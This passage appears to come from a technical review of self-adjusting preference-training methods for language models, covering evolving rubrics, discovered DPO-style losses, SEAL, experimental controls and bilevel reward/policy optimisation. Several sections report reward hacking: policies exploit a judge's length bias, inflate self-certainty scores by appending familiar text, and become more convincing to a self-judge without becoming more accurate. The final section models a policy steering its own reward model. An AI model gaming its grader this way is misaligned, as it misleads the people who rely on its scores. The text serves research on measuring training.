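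Updating the generator on a schedule did not prevent sampled answers from receiving the same score. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, repeated EvoLM's set-up for 1,000 steps and tested it on 100 fixed prompts. The share of prompts on which every sampled answer received the same score was 32% at step 200, stayed between 27% and 29% from step 400 to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. The average score over five benchmarks rose only from 60.8% to 61.0% in the second half of the run.

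Equal scores can mean that the rubric is too coarse or that the answers have become nearly identical, and a new rubric helps only in the first case. RACE, Chen and colleagues' method, therefore measures how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. It excludes prompts with tied scores from the policy's update and saves those with varied answers for training the rubric generator. It switches to training the generator when too many prompts have high, nearly equal scores. RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, against 71.3% for EvoLM and 71.0% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. The eight benchmarks do not include HumanEval+. The baseline figures match those in Li and colleagues' own table, so they are not an independent test of EvoLM's lead.

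### Anchoring the new criteria

EvoRubrics uses existing rubrics to guide the criteria a model writes. Ding and colleagues add two small sets of trainable weights to one frozen model, one for the policy and one for the rubric generator. At every step, the policy writes several answers and the generator writes several rubrics. A frozen judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each answer under each rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward gives equal weight to four quantities:

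- **Discrimination:** the standard deviation of the scores the rubric gives to the policy's answers.
- **Diversity:** the average difference in meaning between its criteria, calculated from text embeddings.
- **Alignment:** the judge's rating of its similarity to a rubric that already exists for the prompt. This is the method's stand-in for agreement with human preferences.
- **Constructiveness:** the improvement when the policy revises its answers with the new rubric in view, measured with the existing rubric.

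The first two can be high for pointless criteria. The last two supply a direction, and both depend on rubrics from outside the training loop. Ding and colleagues also tested a self-supervised version that drops the alignment term and measures constructiveness with the generated rubric itself. These are their results for Qwen3-4B, trained on HealthBench prompts:

| Model | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, second turn | FollowBench |
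|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5% | 56.0% | 6.8 | 47.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 23.8% | 45.7% | 6.4 | 38.8% |
| RL with HealthBench's rubrics, fixed | 27.8% | 42.2% | 4.0 | 32.5% |
| RL with EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.1 | 53.9% |
| RL with self-supervised EvoRubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 4.8 | 34.5% |

RaR-Medicine is another medical benchmark, MT-Bench scores general conversation out of ten, and FollowBench measures how often an answer meets every constraint in an instruction. Without the existing rubrics, EvoRubrics kept most of its improvement on HealthBench but scored below the original model on the other three. These drops are consistent with drift, but training on the fixed rubrics caused similar ones. Narrow medical training may therefore be harmful by itself, and the full version of EvoRubrics may somehow avoid the harm.

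These are single runs, and the same judge scored the answers in training and in the tests. The advantage over fixed rubrics on HealthBench shrank from 8.9 points with the 4-billion-parameter model to 3.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model's ablations, a frozen generator still beat HealthBench's own rubrics, so updating the generator accounts for only part of the gain.

The similarly named *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a base rubric in the reward throughout training and lets the model add to it. The original model usually writes the base rubric before reinforcement learning begins. For each prompt, the current policy writes eight answers, then reads them and proposes four sets of extra criteria. A frozen copy of the original model, the "Meta-Verifier", rejects criteria that are false, unsupported or redundant. A frozen grader, GPT-OSS-120B, applies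 the rest.

The generator gets a higher reward when its criteria pass verification, when they distinguish between the current answers, and when their scores correlate with those from the other proposed sets. The policy's reward is its score on the base rubric plus its score on the added criteria, minus a penalty for excessive length. A memory holds up to ten added criteria per prompt and drops a criterion once every answer meets it or avoids the error it penalises. A base criterion that every answer meets also adds nothing to the update, but it stays, so an answer that stops meeting it loses points.

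Guan and colleagues provide better evidence for updating the generator than either of the other two papers. They trained each method with three random seeds and used a judge from a different model family, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade the results. Adding criteria from an untrained generator gave little or no improvement over fixed rubrics, but scores rose when the generator was also trained, as in EvoRubric. With Qwen3-8B, the average over five medical, writing and science benchmarks was 52.9 for fixed rubrics, 53.2 with the untrained generator and 56.3 for EvoRubric. With Qwen3-14B, the averages were 59.1, 59.1 and 61.1.

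On HealthBench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.1 with the full EvoRubric method, 42.3 when GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria, and 41.6 when the generator received no reward of its own. In a blind comparison on 50 medical prompts, human annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer overall in 42% of cases and the answer from the run without a generator reward in 28%. However, they more often judged EvoRubric's answer to be the less complete of the two.

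When the Meta-Verifier was removed, annotators judged 39% of the final added criteria for 20 prompts invalid, compared with 5% when it was in place. The invalid criteria included factual errors and arbitrary demands about style or length. The policy still improved on HealthBench, from 34.2 to 43.1, but on a second medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med, it scored 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3. The reward in this run still included agreement between the proposed rubrics, but one model writes all of them, so they can share the same mistake.

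### Searching for a better loss

A rubric changes the score an answer receives. The loss determines what training does with a score or a label. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to invent alternatives to the DPO loss:

1. GPT-4 receives the code for several known losses, together with the benchmark score each achieved.
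2. It writes code for a new loss, and a program checks that the code runs.
3. The new loss replaces DPO's in a standard training run on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the same preference pairs and settings.
4. MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, scores the trained model, and the result goes back to GPT-4 for the next proposal.

After about 100 candidates, Lu and colleagues tested the best ones on other tasks and chose one, which they named DiscoPOP. With m for the same margin in implicit reward that DPO uses, its loss is:

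```
loss(m)  =  [ 1 − σ(m / 0.05) ] × log(1 + e^−m)   +   σ(m / 0.05) × e^−m
```

The first part contains the DPO loss and the second an exponential loss. The weights are equal at m = 0. The DPO part dominates when the policy orders the pair wrongly, and the exponential part when it orders the pair correctly. Because the weights change so quickly around zero, the curve has an odd shape:

| Margin m | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
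|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DiscoPOP loss | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The DPO loss falls steadily as the margin m grows, while the DiscoPOP loss has a dip near m = −0.12 and a hump just above zero. Every pair starts at m = 0, between the two, where the loss rises with the margin. The first training step on a pair considered alone therefore lowers its margin, moving the model towards the rejected answer. Updates from other pairs and the large steps of real training can carry the margin over the hump, but it can also stay in the dip. This may explain why a model that Lu and colleagues trained to write positive film reviews mostly wrote negative ones when beta was 0.01. At beta values of 2.5 and above, training collapsed. The search that found the loss had used only beta = 0.05.

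DiscoPOP's improvement over DPO was small. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.8%, compared with 12.8% for the team's own DPO run and 14.7% for the publicly released DPO model. DPO did slightly better on summarisation. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score in the search reached 11.4% on AlpacaEval 2, below DPO, which suggests that the search partly selected losses that scored well by luck or because of peculiarities of MT-Bench.

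Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, searched a family of losses that they call Mirror Preference Optimization. One version maximises:

```
ψ( π(y_w) )  +  lambda × g( h(π(y_w)) − h(π(y_l)) )
```

The first term rewards imitation of the preferred answer, and the second rewards a gap between the two answers. Small neural networks, constrained to be increasing functions, represent ψ, g and h. A second version keeps the reference model and includes DPO as a special case. An evolutionary algorithm makes 256 slightly altered copies of the loss, trains an agent with each, measures the agents' true reward, and moves the networks' parameters towards the alterations that worked best.

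Training 256 language models per step would be very expensive, so the search used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The task was to teach a four-legged "ant" that could already walk to avoid using one leg. The dataset had 1,280 pairs of movements, and Alfano and colleagues deliberately flipped some labels. These are average true rewards, where an agent trained directly on the task earns 3,900 and the original walker 1,700:

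| Loss | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| Loss found with 30% of labels flipped | 3,931 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the policy disagrees with the label. The discovered loss reverses this weighting. It mostly imitates the preferred example on those pairs, and pushes the two examples apart more strongly once the policy agrees with the label. This works well when many labels are wrong, but the search had access to the true reward in the same simulated task, which nobody has for a language model. The losses with a learned g performed poorly when Alfano and colleagues used them on language models. The suspected reason is that the preference data cover far fewer of the possible answers, which makes an aggressive loss easier to over-optimise.

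### Changing the weights during a run

What did transfer to language models was a hand-designed loss based on the same observations, Temporally-Aware Mirror Preference Optimization (TA-MPO). It gradually shifts the weight from imitation to preference:

```
maximise  (1 − α(t)) × log π(y_w)
          +  α(t) × log σ( beta × [ log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) ] − γ )

α(t)  =  σ( 20 × (t − 0.75) )
```

Here t is the fraction of training completed, and γ sets the margin at which the preference term starts to weaken. The weight on preferences is below 1% halfway through the run, 50% three-quarters of the way through, and 99% at the end. The policy therefore learns to produce good answers before it learns to rank them, and one run replaces the usual two stages.

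With Mistral 7B, TA-MPO won 41.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons and DPO won 32.8%. Correcting for length reduced these to 30.6% and 29.5%. On one of the two Gemma datasets, DPO led after the correction, 31.0% to 29.1%.

TA-MPO's weights depend only on time. DiscoPOP's depend on the policy's current margin, but so do the gradient weights in ordinary DPO. People or an earlier search set all three formulas before training begins, so these count as fixed preference methods even though their weights change.

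### Models that write their own training data and settings

SEAL gives a model more control over how it learns. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write "self-edits" containing fine-tuning data, training settings or both. They trained a temporary copy of the model on each self-edit and tested the copy. They then trained the original model to write more self-edits like those that led to good results.

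In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B read a passage and wrote out its implications as training data. After training on this data, it answered 39.7% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the text. That rose to 47.0% after two rounds in which it learned from test results how to write better data. Training it on data written by GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose how to turn a few example puzzles into more training data, as well as the learning rate and the number of passes. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% on a small set of puzzles selected because they could be solved with suitable settings. The data and settings a model produces can be unusual, because only the test result counts, and the test questions and answers come from outside the model.

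### Self-modification and outside search

In SEAL and the three rubric methods, each round of training updates the model that writes the next round's data or criteria, so an error can feed back into training within a single run. In DiscoPOP and Mirror Preference Optimization, a separate search produces candidate losses, and each is used to train a fresh model that cannot alter it. The search can still overfit to the benchmark that guides it, but developers can test the resulting loss on other tasks before anyone uses it.

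| Method | What changes | What makes the change | What the trained model cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | All the criteria | The policy's own weights, in a second role | The judge, the prompts, both reward formulas, and the rule that later answers are better |
| EvoRubrics | All the criteria | A generator trained alongside the policy | The judge, the prompts, the reward formula and, in the full version, the existing rubrics |
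| EvoRubric | Criteria added to a base rubric | The policy's own weights, in a second role | The base rubric, the Meta-Verifier, the grader and the reward formulas |
| DiscoPOP | The loss, between runs | GPT-4 | The preference labels, the loss during a run, and the benchmark that selects it |
| Mirror Preference Optimization | The loss, between runs | An evolutionary search | The preference labels, the loss during a run, and the true reward that guides the search |
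| SEAL | Fine-tuning data and some settings | The model in training | The source material, the test and its answers, and the settings on offer |

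## Separating the effect of self-adjustment from fresh data and extra training

Papers on self-adjusting methods usually report an improvement over DPO or the starting model, but self-adjustment may not be the only cause. A self-adjusting run usually also trains on answers from the current policy, goes through more rounds, and uses more computing power for sampling and grading. The final grader is often a language model, like the training judge, and may favor the same kinds of answers.

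### A two-by-two comparison

An experiment to isolate the effect of the changing signal would test all four combinations of old or fresh answers with a frozen or updated judge. The win rates below are invented.

| | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old answers | Offline DPO: 30% | An updated judge relabels the stored answers each round: 31% |
| Fresh answers | Iterative or online DPO: 44% | Self-adjusting method: 46% |

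Here the self-adjusting method beats offline DPO by 16 points, but 14 of them come from the fresh answers. Updating the judge adds 2.

When the policy judges itself, the frozen judge should be a copy of that policy from before training, because any other model would differ in quality as well as in being frozen. The four runs also need equal budgets for training steps, sampled answers and gradings. Meta-Rewarding collects 77 grades per prompt in each round, while offline DPO on existing labels collects none. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that frequent calls to a judge can make online training much more expensive. The test also needs an outside grader, such as people or an answer key.

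Published experiments cover the left-hand column well and the bottom row in part. None appear to cover the top-right cell, so it's unclear whether updating the judge would help without fresh answers.

### Fresh answers with a frozen judge

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss and varied how often the model that writes the training answers received the policy's latest weights. In the offline run, the answer-writing model kept its starting weights, while in the fully online run it received new weights after every training step.

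For open-ended chat, a frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored answers to 1,000 user prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers against a key. The chat and mathematics results below come from separate runs, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge | MATH500 |
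|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 32.0% | 27.8% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.2% | 53.7% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1% | 43.0% | 57.2% |
| DPO, new weights every step | 83.1% | 62.8% | 50.4% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 59.1% | 54.3% | 58.1% |

Fresh answers added 23 to 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, depending on the judge, and 5 points on MATH500. The grading standard stayed the same in every run. So if a self-adjusting method beats offline DPO by 20 points on AlpacaEval, its changing signal may have contributed nothing to that gain.

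The answers don't have to come from the latest version of the model either. In mathematics, generating answers with weights updated only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on MATH500, as good as updating them every step. A method that samples new answers only once per round could therefore get much of the same benefit. In chat, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found that training with a 100-step interval was too unstable with their settings.

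The choice of which answers to compare can change the result of training even when every label follows the same preferences. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. People prefer C to A 70% of the time, C to B 75% of the time, and A to B 99% of the time, so C is the best answer. If the data contain all three equally often, DPO favours C. If 70% of the sampled answers are B, A and C face B in most of their comparisons. A then wins 87% of its comparisons with other answers and C wins 74%, so DPO favours A. New samples from the policy change these proportions, which can change the result without any change in the judge.

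Fresh answers are not always better. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral 7B model that had received only supervised fine-tuning learned more from pairs written by a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, than from pairs of its own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it learned more from their own answers. A study that varies the age of the answers therefore also needs to account for their quality.

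Some side effects also occur with a frozen judge. In the chat runs, the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer answers, and its answers generally grew longer during training. The fully online chat run also lowered MATH500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

Comparisons also need to control for the reference model, which some iterative methods replace between rounds. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short answers, with lower accuracy, when the reference model stayed unchanged.

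### Extra training without a better signal

Extra training can raise a benchmark score even when the reward carries no information. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

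Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the benchmark problems. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Zuo and colleagues obtained their large gain using majority votes with this model and benchmark, so the votes may not explain all of that gain.

A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control. Zhao and colleagues report that random rewards made training collapse in their set-up, while Intuitor, which rewards the policy's confidence (self-certainty), produced stable improvements.

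The stopping point can also determine which method scores higher. Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor's self-scoring with training on correct answers, using the same problems and settings. After 10 steps, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on GSM8K with Intuitor and 75.8% with training on correct answers. By the end of training, the scores were 79.2% and 82.6%, respectively. The ranking also reversed on MATH500.

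*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated training on a model's own text without preference labels. The study concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it provides no direct evidence about preference methods. In each of three rounds, an OLMo-2 model wrote a billion tokens and then continued pre-training on them. In some runs the model wrote each text from scratch, and in others it continued from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

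No setting improved the average over six benchmarks. After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Filtering the text by how predictable it was to the model didn't help. As a control, Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second training stage. This raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so the training settings probably didn't cause the decline.

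Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported successes in self-training probably come from pipelines designed by people, which bring in outside knowledge through prompts, task selection and filtering. They did not run such a pipeline for comparison, so this is an inference, but it fits the self-scoring loops, where people write the judge prompt and the rule for choosing pairs. The corresponding control in preference training would keep the fresh answers and the number of rounds but assign the labels at random.

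### Graders that share the judge's tastes

A bias toward longer answers is the easiest shared bias to measure. Suppose a grader prefers a model's answer to a competing answer with probability σ(q + l), where q is the difference in quality and l is a bonus for extra length. If the answers are equally good but the length bonus is 0.4, the model wins 60% of comparisons. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval fits a statistical model of this general kind to the grader's choices, then calculates the win rate with the length term set to zero.

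Correcting win rates for answer length can change a conclusion. On Mistral 7B, the correction cut the lead of Alfano and colleagues' time-weighted loss over DPO from 8.8 points to 1.1. When answers grow longer, raw win rates alone give little evidence of better quality.

Controlling for length does not remove other shared biases, such as a preference for confident wording, and using a different model as the grader may not remove them either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Gemma-3-12B policy trained on GSM8K problems with its own judgement as the reward. On 256 held-out problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs, while accuracy against the answer key stayed between 23% and 26%.

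A second judge, Qwen3-4B, graded the answers from two of those three runs. It accepted 34.5% of the incorrect answers before training and 62% and 64% after, so a test relying on it would have confirmed a false improvement. When Qwen3-4B instead solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted only about 0.5% of incorrect answers. Using that check as the reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, but the pass rate stayed close to the true accuracy.

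Even with length-controlled scores, the choice of grader can change which of two methods scores higher. In Lanchantin and colleagues' Arena-Hard results, online DPO beat GRPO by 5.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader and lost by 3.9 with GPT-4o. Many reported advantages of self-adjusting methods are no larger than this.

### Frozen and updated signals on fresh answers

The bottom row of the two-by-two comparison needs fresh answers in both runs. Four experiments come close:

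| What updates | Result when frozen | Result when updated | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge with fixed rubrics (Ye and colleagues) | 0.446 | 0.486 | HealthBench's hard questions, graded by GPT-4.1 |
| Rubric generator (EvoLM) | 68.3% | 69.3% | Average of twelve benchmarks |
| Generator of extra criteria (EvoRubric, 8B) | 53.2 | 56.3 | Five benchmarks, graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Self-certainty scorer (Intuitor) | Accuracy collapses near step 100 | Stable | Validation accuracy |

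Updating helped in all four, by one to four points in the three with final scores. Fresh answers gave much larger gains in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, although the benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison.

The first experiment is the cleanest test of a prompted judge, because the frozen judge is the policy's starting model and both runs use the same rubrics. In the two rubric experiments, training the generator takes additional computation. EvoLM's frozen generator had already been trained and EvoRubric's had not, which may partly explain why EvoRubric shows the larger difference. All four teams used Qwen models, as did 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy.

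The self-certainty result is the most dramatic of the four. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the policy exploited a frozen scorer near step 100, while an updated scorer went unexploited for 150 steps. Zhao and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, used 224 answers per training step, a quarter of the number in their main runs.

The policy can exploit self-certainty by appending an already solved problem, because the score is an average over all the tokens in an answer. If a 400-token answer has an average score of 12 and the policy adds 400 tokens of familiar text with an average of 18, the overall average rises to 15, even though the original answer is no better.

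Updating the scorer doesn't remove this weakness from the formula, because familiar text can still raise the average when the current policy does the scoring. The stable run may only mean that the policy hadn't yet learned to exploit it. Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues makes it less likely that updating prevents exploitation. When they used self-certainty directly as the loss instead of as a reward in GRPO, the policy exploited it and performance collapsed, although the measure changed with the policy there too. Gupta and Joshi list the question as unresolved because two other teams saw updated self-certainty collapse in longer runs.

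Other experiments, including *Grad2Reward*, replace the self-judge with an outside model, so they don't isolate the effect of updating from the effect of using a different judge. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a separate judge model, AutoJ, graded the answers throughout the self-rewarding loop. Its 6-billion-parameter version gave results broadly comparable to those from self-judging, and the paper suggests that self-judging may have no advantage over a stronger reward model.

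The paper's own method takes rejected answers from an earlier model and uses a later one to guide the choice of preferred answers. It beat the original Self-Rewarding loop both when the policy graded itself and when a separate judge did, so in this case a better choice of pairs helped with either judge.

### A large gain from a fixed loss

Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO) trains a model to revise its answers without changing the training signal. Choi and colleagues use one model as both writer and reviser. The writer answers a prompt x with y and is trained to leave little to improve. The reviser takes x and y and is trained to produce a new answer y′ that people would prefer to y. KL penalties keep both close to the reference model.

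This sounds as if it needs two models competing during training, but Choi and colleagues turn it into an ordinary loss on stored pairs. The derivation begins much like DPO's. With p(y′ ≻ y) for the probability that people prefer y′ to y, the best reviser is:

```
π†(y′ | y, x)  =  π_ref(y′ | y, x) × exp( p(y′ ≻ y) / beta ) / Z(x, y)
```

The reviser can also leave y unchanged, and an answer compared with itself has a preference probability of 1/2. Solving the equation for both cases and subtracting removes Z:

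```
p(y′ ≻ y)  =  1/2  +  beta × log[ π†(y′ | y, x) / π_ref(y′ | y, x) ]
                   −  beta × log[ π†(y | y, x) / π_ref(y | y, x) ]
```

The human label is used in place of the probability on the left, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. A second squared-error term trains the writer together with the reviser. At the optimum, the writer favours answers that the trained reviser is more likely than the reference model to leave unchanged. The pairs, labels and loss are fixed before training.

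Choi and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 93,000 human-labelled pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles from the XSum dataset. GPT-4 compared its summaries with human-written ones. SRPO's win rate was 10.5 points higher than DPO's with no revisions and 15.2 points higher after five revisions, when SRPO's rate reached about 90%. A sixth revision didn't help. SRPO's lead was smaller on Reddit posts, which resembled the training data. Asking the DPO model to revise its own summaries didn't improve them.

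More than two-thirds of SRPO's 15-point lead over DPO was present in the first draft of the summaries. The rest comes from revision, which requires five more generations per summary. The DPO baseline used the settings from its original paper, including a learning rate half of SRPO's, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Even so, SRPO achieved this gain with a fixed training target, and a developer who saw a gain of the same size from a self-adjusting method could easily credit the moving target.

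*InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) also uses a fixed loss on stored pairs. During training, the model is given the other answer in the pair when it scores each one. The trained model needs only the prompt, so the method requires no extra generation. Li and colleagues report higher win rates than several DPO-style methods, with and without correction for length.

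## Nested optimisation, and a policy that influences its own reward

When developers retrain a reward model on a policy's latest answers, the reward model learns from what the policy writes while the policy learns to write answers the reward model scores highly. Most pipelines train the two in turn and treat each as fixed while the other trains. Several papers instead treat training both models as a single nested optimisation problem, which makes it possible to calculate what the alternating approach leaves out.

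### One problem inside another

In *bilevel optimisation*, the objective of one problem depends on the solution of a second. Game theorists call this structure a Stackelberg game. A leader chooses first, and a follower responds with the best choice available. The leader can predict this response and allow for it.

Suppose a company spends *a* on advertising, and a rival always matches it by spending *b* = *a*. The company's profit is 6a − a² − ab. If the company treats its rival's spending as fixed, its best choice is (6 − b)/2. When the two take turns adjusting, they settle at a = b = 2, and the company earns 4. If it allows for the matching, its profit is 6a − 2a², which peaks at a = 1.5 and gives 4.5. The difference shows up in the derivative:

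```
full derivative  =  direct effect of a  +  effect of b  ×  response of b to a
                 =  (6 − 2a − b)        +  (−a)         ×  1
```

At a = b = 2 the direct effect is zero, so a company that looks only at this term sees no reason to change. The full derivative is −2, so it would do better by spending less.

Preference training allows two orderings. Either the reward leads and the policy responds, or the policy leads and the reward model responds.

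### The reward designer leads

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put reward design at the upper level. The designer chooses a reward, the policy trains on it, and the designer evaluates the policy that results. Applied to RLHF, the problem is:

```
upper level:  choose the reward r that best predicts human choices
              between pairs of behaviours produced by π_r
lower level:  π_r is the policy that maximises r
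```

An ordinary RLHF loop collects comparisons, fits a reward to them, retrains the policy and repeats. The fitting step treats the comparisons as a fixed dataset, even though a different reward would have produced a different policy, and so different behaviour to compare. PARL's gradient includes this effect of the reward on the comparison data.

The designer needs to know how the trained policy would change if the reward changed slightly. The slope of the policy's objective is zero at its optimum and must be zero again at the new optimum after the reward changes, which determines how far the policy's parameters move. Solving for that movement requires inverting the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. PARL also uses a policy trained for a limited number of steps in place of the fully trained one.

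Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient at the upper level over T updates shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The algorithm therefore approaches a reward that small changes no longer improve, but this may not be the best reward. The proof assumes that the policy's problem has a unique optimum that gradient steps can reach, and that the algorithm uses exact derivatives.

The PARL experiments used simulated robots that learned to walk, open a door and press a button. A program with access to the true reward gave feedback in place of a human, with some errors added on purpose. PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods that alternate between updating the reward and the policy. After half a million steps in the door task, the robot trained with PARL opened the door, while one trained with PEBBLE, an alternating method, got stuck. The policies were far smaller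 than language models, for which inverting the Hessian is impractical.

### Reducing two levels to one

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, kept this ordering but found a way to avoid the Hessian. With a KL penalty, the lower-level problem has the exact solution on which DPO relies, so the policy's implicit reward can replace r at the upper level. Only one problem remains:

```
maximise  E[ log σ( m ) ]
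```

Here m is the same margin in implicit reward that DPO uses. The only difference from DPO is that the average is over answers the policy writes itself. Changing the policy now has two effects. It changes the margin m for each pair, which gives the usual DPO gradient, and it changes which pairs come up, which adds a term:

```
extra term  =  E[ ( ∇ log π(y_w | x)  +  ∇ log π(y_l | x) )  ×  log σ( m ) ]
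```

The last factor is −0.13 for a pair that the policy orders correctly with a margin of 2, and −2.13 for one that it orders wrongly by the same margin. The extra term therefore makes correctly ordered pairs more common relative to wrongly ordered ones. Ding and colleagues describe this as efficient exploration, because a wide margin requires two quite different answers. But it also steers sampling away from the pairs the policy gets wrong, which DPO weights most heavily.

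SAIL can also take some of the labels from the policy. The probability that y_w is the better answer becomes a mixture:

```
q  =  lambda × σ( m )  +  (1 − lambda) × (preference estimated from the original labels)
```

If lambda were 1, the objective for a pair would be p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the policy's own preference for one of the answers. This equals −0.67 when p is 0.6, and −0.33 when p is either 0.9 or 0.1. Greater certainty raises the objective whichever answer is better, so only the original labels can indicate which answer the policy should favour.

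Ding and colleagues tested three versions, each mixing new material into ordinary DPO training. In one, the policy relabelled stored answers. In another, it wrote new answers and labelled them itself, and in the third, a frozen reward model labelled the new answers. They trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset.

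| Training | Phi-3 win rate | Llama 3 win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama 3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 31.3% | 34.0% | 8.26 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 39.1% | 8.44 | 8.05 |
| Stored answers, policy's labels | 40.9% | 36.4% | 8.15 | 8.08 |
| New answers, policy's labels | 46.7% | 50.4% | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| New answers, reward model's labels | 42.3% | 47.2% | 8.37 | 8.61 |

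The version with stored answers nearly fills the empty cell in the two-by-two comparison of answers (old or fresh) and judges (frozen or updated). It isn't a clean test, because only part of the training used the policy's labels and the loss had an extra term. Its win rate was higher than DPO's with Phi-3 and lower with Llama 3.

Both versions with new answers had clearly higher win rates than DPO, whether the model or a reward model labelled the answers. This fits the earlier evidence that fresh answers account for most of the gain. Ding and colleagues left iterative DPO out of their main comparisons because of the resources it requires, so the results don't show how much the extra gradient terms added. Generating and labelling answers also takes time. In tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, training took longer than DPO by 12% with stored answers, 86% with new answers the model labelled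 itself, and 189% with new answers labelled by the reward model.

### The policy leads

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study the opposite ordering. The policy chooses how to answer, and the reward model responds by retraining on those answers. With θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's, U for the true reward and J for the usual RLHF objective (average score minus the KL penalty), the problem is:

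```
maximise  F(θ)  =  J( θ, φ*(θ) )

φ*(θ)  =  the φ that minimises  L  =  E[ ½ × ( r_φ(x, y) − U(x, y) )² ]
```

The reward model's loss L is an average over the policy's own answers. The policy is therefore maximising the score that it will get from a reward model retrained on its answers. (Gauthier and colleagues begin with direct scores like these and later extend the result to preference pairs.)

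As in the advertising example, the derivative has two parts:

```
dF/dθ  =  ∂J/∂θ                     +   ∂J/∂φ × dφ*/dθ
          usual policy gradient         steering term
```

The usual policy gradient raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its score. The steering term is the effect of the policy's answers on the reward model's next parameters.

1. After retraining, the slope of the reward model's loss is zero. It must be zero again if the policy changes slightly and the reward model retrains. With H for the Hessian of that loss, this means H × dφ\*/dθ + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0, so dφ\*/dθ = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.
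2. The policy affects the reward model's loss only by changing how often each answer appears. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂φ∂θ is therefore an average over answers, in which each answer's loss gradient ∇ℓ(y) multiplies ∇ log π(y).
3. Write I(y) = −H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(y). Statisticians call this an influence function: it gives the direction in which the reward model's parameters move when training gives answer y slightly more weight. Write g for the average gradient of the reward over the policy's answers, which is the direction that raises their scores overall.

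The steering term then has the same form as the policy gradient, so the two combine into one formula:

```
dF/dθ  =  E[ ( r(y) + ⟨ g, I(y) ⟩ ) × ∇ log π(y) ]  −  gradient of the KL penalty
```

The expression in the inner brackets is the *effective reward*. The inner product ⟨g, I(y)⟩ is positive when training the reward model on answer y would raise the scores of the policy's answers in general. Standard iterative RLHF omits this term and alternates between training the policy on r alone and retraining the reward model.

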